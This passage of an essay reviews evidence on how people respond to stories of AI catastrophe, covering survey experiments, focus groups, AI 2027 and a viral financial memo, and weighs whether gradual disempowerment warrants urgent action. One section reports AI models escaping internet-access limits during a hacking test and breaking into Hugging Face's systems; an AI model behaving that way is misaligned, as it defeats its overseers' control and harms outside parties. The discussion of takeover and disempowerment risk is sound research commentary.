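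People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent fall in concern about present harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, but in the third it hardly changed.

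A few headlines about extinction can therefore make it seem slightly more believable. The experiments don't show whether a gradual account would have a larger effect, because no participants read one. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to a measure of urgency than a rating is, but their article concentrates on the three ratings.

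Attending an hour-long event with a speaker might change people's views more than reading five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys from 89 of them.

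The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies continued largely without outside interference. People chose from seven ranges, and the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. With ranges this wide, a few people can move the median by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

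Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

These people chose to attend an evening lecture about a book with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. Some may also have given higher answers afterwards because they had just listened to Soares for an hour. The result shows that such an audience can take a very unfamiliar endpoint seriously. It doesn't test either claim, because everyone heard the same talk. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell which one people had in mind.

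Even a persuasive case for a risk may not raise people's estimates. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, describes informal polls of around 570 people. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments (including a control), rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. Perhaps they realized from the argument how many things would have to be true, or perhaps they corrected a hasty first answer. The polls were too informal to settle this, but unlike most of the other studies, they measured persuasiveness and probability separately.

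### What specialists found convincing

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Vael Gates and Collin Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study of about 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from those with papers at three major conferences. They read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

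Machine-learning researchers in one study preferred technical pieces by others in their field. The most popular was Jacob Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI*, and the least popular was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In their comments, participants often objected to philosophical approaches and to a focus on existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence and material that was realistic rather than speculative.

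This seems to support the first claim, but a reader of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk. People may have agreed with it because it gave them less to disagree with. Participants could also see who had written each piece, and they all received the pieces in the same order. Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's series, so the contrast may have made the talk seem more speculative. The list included a talk by Paul Christiano, but it was about current alignment research, not his story of gradual failure in *What failure looks like*.

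Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. He gave each participant one of four readings at random, so reading order could not affect the results, and 87 continued past the reading. The first text was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about AI that doesn't share human goals. The second was an older warning by Bill Joy that focused on other technologies, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it didn't discuss existential risk.

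Before and after reading, the participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their concern rose slightly, but for every text the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Russell's text got the best ratings when Field asked whether the arguments and evidence were "plausible and convincing".

That question combines two judgments, so an expert who finds a scenario plausible but thinks the evidence for it is poor has to give a single answer to both. The groups were also small. If the 87 people were spread evenly, each text had about 22 readers, and a comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.84 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed fairly large differences between the texts.

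One participant complained that their reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama in place of evidence. Both complaints are about missing support between the steps, and a gradual story can lack that support as easily as a takeover story. When asked for the main misconception about catastrophic AI risk, another expert named the idea that it comes from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The expert's examples were fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. So at least one specialist finds the gradual account more believable without any prompting, but a single comment can't show how common that view is.

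### What a worry about jobs can show

The messages about jobs and children succeeded, which makes a simple trade-off between plausibility and urgency unlikely. Ordinary harms can move people when they seem personal, so a writer doesn't need strange events to get a response. But fear of losing a job can be largely unrelated to fear that humans will lose control of AI.

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency reads that AI could replace her and signs a petition against the new system. The agency offers her a job in its housing department, and she stops campaigning. The system goes on to decide all claims and then the appeals. Her worry was urgent enough to make her act, but the new job removed it without making that outcome any less likely.

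People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups worried a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with political action. They often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. This makes the high score for the messages about jobs somewhat surprising, since the survey was meant to find the messages most likely to make people act. Perhaps the messages suggested a political response that people wouldn't have thought of themselves, or perhaps people picked the subject they cared about most and gave little thought to what they would do.

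Search data suggest that a single identifiable victim can make an everyday harm feel urgent. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists and executives warned about it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and its connection to an AI chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply at the same time.

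His death was closer to most people's lives than a superintelligent machine would be, but it was also the sudden loss of one identifiable person. Readers might respond much less to a report that chatbots had made a million teenagers slightly lonelier over ten years. The comparison therefore can't show whether people responded to the familiar content or to the suddenness of the event. Search figures can also follow the news without reflecting any lasting wish to act.

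Messages can also connect present harms to later ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most promising narrative in focus groups in July and August 2026 moved from current problems to emerging and then future ones. It is unclear how much of the response came from the familiar problems at the beginning and how much from the future ones at the end.

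### The missing experiment

The simple test with the agency story, in which half the readers get ordinary events and half get odder ones, could also vary the pace. Each reader would get one of four versions at random, all with the same endpoint and length.

| Pace | Mundane events | Strange events |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: fifteen years | Experienced caseworkers retire without successors, and the rules become too intricate for newcomers to learn. | The agency's system gradually develops a private language with other agencies' systems and settles more and more claims in it. |
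| Fast: one month | A budget crisis closes the claims offices, and the agency dismisses its caseworkers and moves every claim to the system. | The systems develop the private language within days and are soon settling every claim in it. |

All four versions would end with the same paragraph. In it, no official can judge or reverse a decision, the same has happened in courts, tax offices and armies, and people can never regain control. Each version would need the same number of steps, victims and words. If only the strange version included a death, for example, the death might explain a difference in urgency.

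The dates are harder to match, because two stories that run at different speeds can't share both a beginning and an end. If a slow story and a fast one both begin this year, the fast one ends much sooner, and readers may find it more urgent for that reason alone. If both end in 2041, the slow one has already begun while the fast one is still fifteen years away, which could make the slow one seem more urgent. The researchers could run the fast versions with both sets of dates and see whether the answers changed. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between mundane and strange stories at the same pace, which is what both claims are about.

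After reading, participants would answer four kinds of question:

- **Plausibility:** How believable was this story, from 0 to 10?
- **Probability:** Of 100 countries that start using AI as this one did, how many would end up in this state by these steps? How many would end up in it by any route?
- **Concern:** How worried are you about an outcome like this?
- **Urgency:** Should somebody act this year to prevent it, or can it wait?

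Answering one question might influence how people answer the next, so the researchers should randomize the order of the questions. They could also offer every participant a real petition to sign, because it takes no effort to say that somebody should act. A control group that read no story would show whether any version changed people's answers.

The researchers would need several sets of four stories, perhaps adding sets about a hospital, a bank and a newspaper. With only one story in each cell, they might mistake readers' dislike of the private language for a reaction to strange events in general, just as one sentence about a therapist lowered the score of a whole theme. A separate group of readers should first rate how familiar and how fast each version seems, because a story that its writer thinks mundane might surprise people who have never dealt with a benefits office.

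The experiment would need about 500 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between mundane and strange stories. It would need about 2,000 to have the same chance of detecting that this difference was a quarter of a standard deviation larger in slow stories than in fast ones. Differences between the hospital, bank and newspaper stories would increase these numbers. Recruiting enough readers should still be feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for one experiment.

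If readers rated the mundane stories more plausible than the others at each pace, but just as urgent, only the claim about plausibility would be right. If they rated the mundane stories less urgent only when the story was slow, neither pace nor familiar content could explain the lower urgency by itself.

A low urgency score could mean that readers don't believe the endpoint, or that they believe it but feel no need to act yet. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations by looking only at readers who believed the endpoint, because people who believed a strange story might already be more anxious about AI. Instead, they could randomly choose half the readers of each version and tell them to assume that the endpoint has a 20% chance of happening. If the mundane stories still seemed less urgent to those readers, disbelief would be an unlikely explanation.

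## Can a story be both believable and urgent?

To make a story of gradual AI failure both believable and urgent, a writer can set it in readers' own lives, connect it to a real incident, or give it dates. Researchers have tested personal stories in large experiments, though not on AI risk. The evidence on real incidents and dates is thinner, and comes from focus groups and the public reaction to two scenarios.

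### Stories about the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer system that helps people write about themselves in a future they haven't experienced. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. The system uses her answers to write an opening, predicts how the imagined event would affect someone in her position, and arranges the effects into a plot. She then continues the story herself. When she pauses, a language model suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

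In the first experiment, with 1,007 adults, the personal story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor, caused by cuts to grants for training specialists. A second group read an expert-written vignette about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 adults, used the same design with a story about a cyberattack on satellites and a vignette from a NATO workshop. The table shows the advantage of the personal stories in standard deviations.

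| Topic | Closeness, against the vignette | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy attitudes, against the vignette | Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The bell-curve estimate used for the lake graphs gives someone who wrote a personal story about a 60% chance of feeling closer to the risk than someone who read the vignette. For policy attitudes, it gives corresponding chances of about 55% for science funding and 65% for satellites.

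The gain in closeness is not very surprising. One question was whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, and they had just spent six minutes imagining it. The satellite result is more impressive because some of those questions came nearer to measuring urgency. Participants said whether they would vote against a candidate who had cut the funding, or oppose a politician who proposed to. These intentions were 0.41 standard deviations stronger than among readers of the vignette. But people stated them minutes after writing about their own ruined day, and nobody checked whether they still felt that way a month later.

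Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's views on science funding were harder to shift because they were already firm. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. In the science experiment, compared with the vignette, the personal story moved the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations and hardly moved anyone else's.

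The topics also differ in pace, which matters more here. Satellites fail on a single day, while a shortage of specialists builds up over years, and the slower topic had the weaker effect on attitudes. Pace may not explain the difference, because the two experiments used different questions and vignettes. Still, the best result for personal stories comes from a sudden event, and the effect could be weaker for a gradual decline.

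One finding from the satellite experiment does suit gradual failure. About a third of the useful comments on what had worked were about dependence that people hadn't noticed before, often on card and phone payments. A claimant similarly depends on an official who can reverse a bad decision, although she may never meet one. If she wrote about a week in which her payments stopped and nobody at the agency could restart them, she might notice that dependence for the first time.

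### When details backfire

Personal stories also had drawbacks, which participants described in their own words. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was both the second most common thing people praised and the second most common thing they complained about. It helped some picture the harm, but others thought it was far too long for the problem they were writing about. Some accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts had caused it.

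In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, raised in 29 of the 78 substantive negative comments. One person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Yet attitudes shifted more in this experiment than in the other one. A story can therefore seem implausible to some readers and still shift attitudes on average, which counts against the view that plausibility has to come first.

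The other drawback was that people thought about themselves and forgot the policy. In the science experiment, 12.8% of the negative comments described this, and in the satellite experiment 16.7% said that the story showed personal disruption without explaining how the attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. Stories of gradual failure are particularly prone to this problem. A reader who imagines losing her benefits will think about her rent and see the retirement of the last experienced caseworker as background, even though that retirement is what makes the story about gradual failure and not just hardship.

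### Letters from 2050

A trial about climate change gives more reason for caution. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a formal policy document. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. A third group read letters in the voice of their own child, which used the child's real name, age and location.

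Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies. Support among parents who read letters differed by 0.05 points or less, on a seven-point scale, from support among those who read the policy document. Each parent could then keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a charity that plants trees. Parents who read letters gave it away three or four percentage points more often, which could easily be chance. A letter from a parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

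The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Powdthavee and colleagues decided in advance to analyse only parents who opened both futures, which left 1,654 of the 2,422 who passed the quality checks. Assuming those 2,422 were divided evenly between the groups, about 82% of the parents given the document opened both futures, compared with 64% of those given a stranger's letters and 59% of those given their child's. The parents who kept going with the letters may have differed from the rest, for example by already caring more about the climate. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a rise of nine or ten percentage points in donations, which would matter to a charity.

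The letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when a stranger wrote them and by 0.30 when the child did. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is tentative. But it would explain why empathy didn't lead to action, since a parent who feels sorry for people in 2050 but thinks the good outcome is unlikely has little reason to help bring it about. Writers of AI scenarios who describe a disaster and then offer a hopeful alternative may have the same problem.

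The letters trial doesn't contradict the As-If Machine experiments, because the letters didn't clearly change how distant climate change seemed. Another difference is that parents read the letters, whereas the As-If Machine participants wrote much of their stories themselves. Writing the story may be what makes a risk feel close, and if so, the method is of little use to someone who publishes an essay. This is a guess, because Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test the writing separately from the personal details.

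### Pointing to something that happened

A writer can also show that part of the story has already come true. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped the limits on their internet access during a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). The research firm Engagious, which was testing messages about AI risk at the time, added the incident to its script.

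Engagious held its first round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks, which had seemed like conjecture in July, no longer seemed implausible in August.

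This is the most direct evidence that a real event can make an AI catastrophe more believable, but it is weak. Engagious published no scores and no number of participants. It didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so differences between the groups or the dates could explain some of the change. The August script also included an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which people liked much better. Either change could have made the rest of the message easier to accept.

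Participants in the July groups supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, a writer who only wants support for testing may not need readers to believe the story's catastrophic ending. But people can agree to a policy in a focus group without thinking it matters much or needs to happen soon.

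The incident has a more basic limitation for gradual stories, because it is a piece of a takeover story. Within days, AI systems broke out of their limits and attacked someone, in a way that reporters could describe. Participants responded by naming *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This does not make it more believable that a benefits agency will forget how to decide claims. For the agency, a comparable incident would be something like a week-long computer failure during which no official could work out what anyone was owed. If engineers then repaired the system and payments resumed, readers would have equally good evidence that dependence is real and that people recover from it.

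### Two scenarios with dates

The two best-known AI scenarios with specific dates both move quickly. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes the following years almost month by month. A fictional company automates its own AI research during 2027. In one ending, the resulting AI systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other, people slow down in time and stay in control.

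The other scenario, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), first appeared online on 22 February 2026 and became known as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It takes the form of a financial memo dated 30 June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Citrini Research called it a scenario, not a prediction.

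Almost everything in the memo is an ordinary business decision. A purchasing manager tells a software supplier that AI could replace its product, and gets a 30% discount. Companies cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI. A software firm that charges per user loses income when its customers have fewer employees, so it also cuts staff and buys more AI. People who have lost good jobs spend less, which pushes companies to make more of the same cuts. Each company's decisions are sensible on their own, but their combined effect is to wreck the economy. This is very close to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

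Citrini Research also used most of the devices that might make such a process feel urgent. A product manager loses her $180,000 job and makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Mastercard's results for the first quarter of 2027 are "the point of no return", and a crash follows that November. The memo includes numbers that anyone can follow, such as new unemployment claims, job openings and labour's share of the economy, which falls from 56% to 46% in four years. The memo ends with a reminder that it is still February 2026 and none of this has begun.

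A story that gives specific dates can become outdated. The memo has share prices peaking in October 2026 and American job openings falling below 5.5 million in the same month, so readers can already begin to compare it with the news. If the numbers don't match, they may dismiss the mechanism as well as the dates, even though the same process could start later. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, but Kokotajlo later said that the authors' estimates were already later than 2027 when they published it.

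The point of no return is also hard to take literally. In the memo, nothing about Mastercard's results prevents Congress from taxing AI or supporting people who lose their jobs, and politicians are still arguing about both more than a year later. The phrase gives readers a memorable date, but the process has no actual point of no return. The ending is also mild by the standards of the gradual stories. The writers think the economy could find a new balance, and nobody permanently loses control of civilisation. Readers alarmed by the memo were therefore not reacting to an existential catastrophe, so their alarm can't show that ordinary steps make one feel urgent.

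Two commentators thought the memo was frightening because of its speed. Li, in *How to Read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a Leader*, wrote that it squeezes what could be 10 to 20 years of change into a few, which makes it both alarming and useful. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, objected that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has. He thought it much likelier that the economy would keep growing while the typical worker lost ground for a decade, and complained that the viral memo was crowding out this scenario. Neither tested how readers respond to pace. But if they are right, a writer can't make a gradual story as urgent as the memo without also making it as fast.

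### What the reception shows

Both scenarios reached a large or powerful audience. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. He was in a position to act on it, but having read it doesn't show that he believed it or did anything differently. No known survey has measured what a representative group of readers thought of either scenario.

The memo seems to have a better kind of evidence, because people appeared to act on it with their own money. On Monday 23 February, the day after it came out, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 1% and the Dow Jones by 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Some companies in the memo fell much further, including American Express by 7.2% and DoorDash by 6.6%, according to The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up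 Wall Street's HALO Trade* (2026).

The memo was only one possible cause of the falls. Over the weekend, President Trump had announced a 15% tariff on imports. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) attributes the day's trading to the tariffs and to investors' fears about companies that might lose out to AI, and doesn't mention the memo. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* (2026) quotes an investment strategist who also cited tension in the Middle East. IBM fell by 13%, its worst day in a quarter of a century, but this came after the AI company Anthropic announced that its software could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's machines run. Software shares had also been falling for weeks, and The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) describes the post's effect on Wall Street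 as brief.

The falls in American Express and DoorDash shares are the best evidence that the memo had some effect. Both did far worse than the market, and the memo had explained how AI would hurt each company. But Reuters reports that financial companies fell more than any other sector that Monday, so American Express would probably have fallen anyway.

Even if the memo caused the whole 1% fall in the S&P 500, which is a generous assumption, that wouldn't mean investors expected it to come true. A 38% fall from the memo's peak of about 8,000 would leave the index near 4,960, 28% below its level before that Monday. If investors otherwise expected prices to stay where they were, a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of the crisis would be enough to explain a 1% fall. A trader could also sell without believing the memo at all, because she expected others to sell.

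Someone who sold DoorDash shares that Monday acted with a kind of urgency, but the sale protected only the seller and did nothing to keep unemployment below 10%. A new job in the housing department would likewise protect only the caseworker who feared for her old one.

Wide circulation is even weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, which told office workers to be afraid, had 85 million views that month, but a view could come from someone who agreed with it, laughed at it or scrolled past it. Some people read the memo to attack it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm responded within the week, saying the memo's real problem was ignorance of basic economics.

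A comment under the memo shows how a reader can be alarmed without wanting to act. The reader was plainly convinced, predicted violent unrest, and thought the world should restrict AI as it restricts nuclear weapons, but added, "It will never happen, but one can dream." This is only one reader, but the comment resembles the result of the letters trial, in which people had stronger feelings but lower expectations.

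### The agency story with a name, a date and a number

The benefits agency example can show how these devices would change a story that really is gradual. This version keeps the five steps and adds a person, the day she loses a right, and a measurable warning sign.

> In 2027 Ruth Bell, a school cook with severe arthritis, claims disability benefit. An AI system drafts a refusal and a caseworker called Tom signs it. Ruth rings him, he reads her file again, and she has her money within a week. By 2030 the system decides routine claims by itself, and by 2032 it decides every claim. Every January, auditors give the remaining officials 100 old files to decide without the system. The officials can decide 94 of them in 2027, 70 in 2030, and 31 in 2033, after Tom and most of his colleagues have retired. On 1 April 2034 a new law ends the right to have a person hear an appeal. Ministers point out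 that officials haven't overturned a decision for two years. In June the system stops Ruth's payments. Another AI system hears her appeal and rejects it in four seconds. Her member of parliament writes to the agency, where nobody can tell whether the decision was right or knows how to reverse it.

Ruth makes the story easier to picture, and her phone call to Tom shows what has been lost by the time she needs it again. Including her barely lowers the story's probability, as long as readers take her as an example. Suppose the five steps together have a 33% chance, as they did when each had an independent 80% chance. If all five happen, an agency that handles many thousands of claims will almost certainly treat somebody like Ruth badly, so the chance is still about 33%. But Ruth deals with the agency only twice, once when it works and once when it doesn't, so readers see a before and an after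 instead of seven years of slow decline. They may also want someone to restore her payments, which would leave the agency unchanged.

The law lowers the story's probability far more. If there is an even chance that such an agency ever gets such a law, the chance of the story drops to 16%. If there is then a one in ten chance that the law takes effect in 2034, it drops to 1.6%. Added detail usually makes a story less probable in this way, though the endpoint is no less likely than before. Many readers will probably still find the story more plausible, because the ministers give a reason for the law that sounds like something ministers would say.

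The date is also what most undermines the idea of a process without a turning point. It wrongly suggests that claimants were safe until 31 March 2034 and that a campaign against the law could have saved them. By then, most of the people who could have judged an appeal had gone. Blocking the law would have preserved Ruth's right to appeal, but only to an official who couldn't understand her file. A writer can reduce this problem by placing the law after the real loss, as this version does, and by saying so. The drawback is that the memorable date then comes when it is already too late to act.

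The auditors' test represents the process more accurately, because the score falls from 94 to 31 with no single year in which control disappears. It is also better evidence of lost control than the sign the ministers mention. Officials might have stopped overturning decisions because the system had stopped making mistakes, but that wouldn't explain why they could no longer decide old files without it. If a writer wants a visible break, she can have Parliament set a minimum score, such as 80 files out of 100. Readers would then see the agency pass one year and fail another, like the lake that froze or didn't, and would know that people had chosen the threshold.

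Adding the test makes the exact story less likely. Suppose only three agencies in ten would run it and publish the results, and that publication would halve the chance of completing the five steps, because newspapers and unions would use the figures. The chance of the whole story is then about 0.25%. The story may also seem less plausible, since readers will wonder why nobody acted on a score of 70. The writer has to explain this, perhaps by having a minister find that training new caseworkers would cost more than the system saved.

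That question could also make the story urgent. In 2030 Tom is still at work, the officials can still decide most of the files, and training new people would still help. Readers who care about Ruth can't help her because she is fictional, but they can ask a real agency this year how many of its old files its staff could still decide without the computer.

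## Should a gradual failure story feel urgent?

A reader who finishes Ruth's story might decide to question her own benefits agency next year instead of this year. Whether that is a mistake depends on how fast the chance of correcting the problem falls, as well as on how bad the ending is. Even an enormous disaster can leave plenty of time if an attempt to prevent it next year is as likely to work as one this year.

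### Acting now or next year

Suppose people can take a single action against some harm, either this year or next. Acting now is better if

*p* × *A* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) > *K*.

Here *p* is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, and *A* is the loss that successful action would avoid. The chance that the action works is *s*₀ now and *s*₁ next year. *K* is what people save by waiting, including the value of anything they learn. On average, acting now avoids a loss of *p* × *A* × *s*₀ and acting next year avoids *p* × *A* × *s*₁, so the left side of the rule is the average loss added by waiting a year.

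Let *A* be £1,000 million and *K* be £3 million. In the gradual case, the agency is losing the staff who can decide claims, and the action is training replacements. In the sudden case, AI systems might seize control of the agency and its payments, and the action is restricting what those systems can reach. The table shows invented figures for both cases, followed by versions with one number changed at a time.

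| Case | *p* | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5 | Act now |
| Gradual, but staff leave more slowly | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 2 | Wait |
| Gradual, but the harm is half as likely | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.5 | Wait |
| Sudden | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | Act now |
| Sudden, but the harm is half as likely | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2 | Wait |

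Delay adds slightly more expected harm in the original gradual case than in the sudden one, because the chance of success falls only a quarter as fast but the harm is five times as likely. Small changes reverse both conclusions. A reader who shares some specialists' doubts about the endpoint might reasonably halve *p* and feel no urgency.

The rule doesn't depend on when the harm happens. If the agency will lose control in fifteen years, but only Tom's generation can train the people who would prevent it, the time to act is before Tom retires. It is therefore a mistake to be calm because 2034 is a long way off, but a reader who thinks caseworkers will be easy to train at any time may be right to be calm. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's similar point that choices made soon could determine whether even a slow "whimper" happens.

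*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. One country's officials might still make most decisions while the last people able to train their successors are leaving. Another country might have handed nearly all decisions to AI but kept enough trained people in reserve to take them back within a month. The first country has more reason to hurry, even though its people have more influence today.

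Waiting can be valuable because new evidence may show that a programme is unnecessary. Suppose the training programme costs 10, and there is a 30% chance that another year of evidence would show it to be unnecessary. Waiting then saves 3 on average, which is the value of *K* in the table. But somebody has to collect the evidence. If the agency never tests whether its officials can decide old files, it will learn nothing about their ability by waiting a year. *K* then falls to almost zero, and the agency should train people now even if staff are leaving slowly.

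### The case for waiting

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work on a gradual loss of influence can wait, though it accepts that the problem will deserve attention while it is happening. The risk that AI systems or a small group of people will seize power is urgent because it may become apparent only when it is too late, and because whoever is behind it will resist attempts to stop them. A gradual loss of influence would happen in view, so people could study it as it developed and respond much better than they can today, perhaps with help from powerful AI. If it went so far that everyone was struggling, everyone would have a strong reason to fix it.

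This claim is stronger than the claim that the chance of success falls slowly. If people will respond better next year than this year, *s*₁ is higher than *s*₀ and the left side of the rule is negative. A worse endpoint then doesn't make action more urgent. In the agency, for example, inspectors in 2030 might have tools that nobody has in 2027 for checking machine decisions, and they might know where to look from several years of mistakes.

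The critic also expects benefits from handing decisions to AI systems that reliably do what people want, because those systems could be more competent than humans. Slowing the agency's automation would leave disabled people waiting eight months for money, and *K* should include that harm from acting early.

Kulveit and colleagues unintentionally provide another argument for waiting when they emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If the best available action has only a 2% chance of working, delay can reduce that chance by at most two percentage points. In the gradual case, a year's delay would lose at most 2, which is less than *K*. But looking for a better plan is a separate action with its own costs and chance of success, and it could be urgent even when no existing remedy is worth the money.

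### Losing the means to respond

*Gradual Disempowerment* predates the critic's post, but one of its arguments serves as a reply. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the decline may undermine people's usual ways of correcting a society's course. People could then see the problem clearly but no longer have the means to do anything about it.

Voting is one of those means. Ruth's neighbours can elect a government that promises to return decisions to humans, but by 2034 that government would have few officials able to make them. Ministers might rely on AI systems to explain the existing law and draft its replacement. A free election would therefore change less in 2034 than in 2027.

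Workers lose their leverage earlier. Caseworkers can force the minister to negotiate while somebody still has to sign every draft, but by step 3 a strike does the government very little harm.

People also need informed judgement to know what to vote or strike for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes losing that judgement from ordinary deference. Following a machine's advice isn't necessarily a loss, but it becomes one if the person comes to see the world less accurately or to make choices that don't reflect their own values. An official who signs a machine's draft letter because he has checked it is still using his judgement, but he wouldn't be if he signed the same letter when he could no longer check it.

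Kulveit and colleagues give another reason to think *s*₁ will be lower than *s*₀. Rules that limit the use of AI sacrifice some of its benefits, so as those benefits grow, firms and governments gain more by getting around the rules. Requiring a human decision on every appeal might cost the agency little this year, but it will look far too expensive once the machine can process an appeal in four seconds.

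Whether AI can help, as the critic hopes, depends on whose AI it is. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a personal essay by a member of Kulveit's team, argues that powerful companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems. By then, it argues, weaker AI will already have spread through those institutions, reduced the role of humans in them and changed their incentives. The essay also describes people who expect the state to fix the economy, and then culture to fix the state, without noticing that all three need humans less than before.

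In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, someone speaking for the team adds that even giving everyone a perfectly loyal assistant might not solve cooperation problems.

These arguments show how people could lose the ability to respond, but not how fast that would happen or whether they would gain new ways to respond. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and stay competitive. If such delegates worked, citizens might be better able to correct their governments in 2034 than they are now.

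The essay also reports that intelligent people tend to turn away from the argument towards more familiar risks. In reply, one researcher admitted to an impulse to dismiss it because they had many ideas about technical safety and none about this problem. Someone who stays calm for that reason hasn't judged that waiting is safe. But the essay's author admits not knowing what explains the pattern, and a writer shouldn't assume that every calm reader is avoiding the subject.

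### Evidence for each side

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. The first two will probably rise whichever side is right, because the critic also expects people to hand over most of their work to AI. Measuring corrections would again be more useful.

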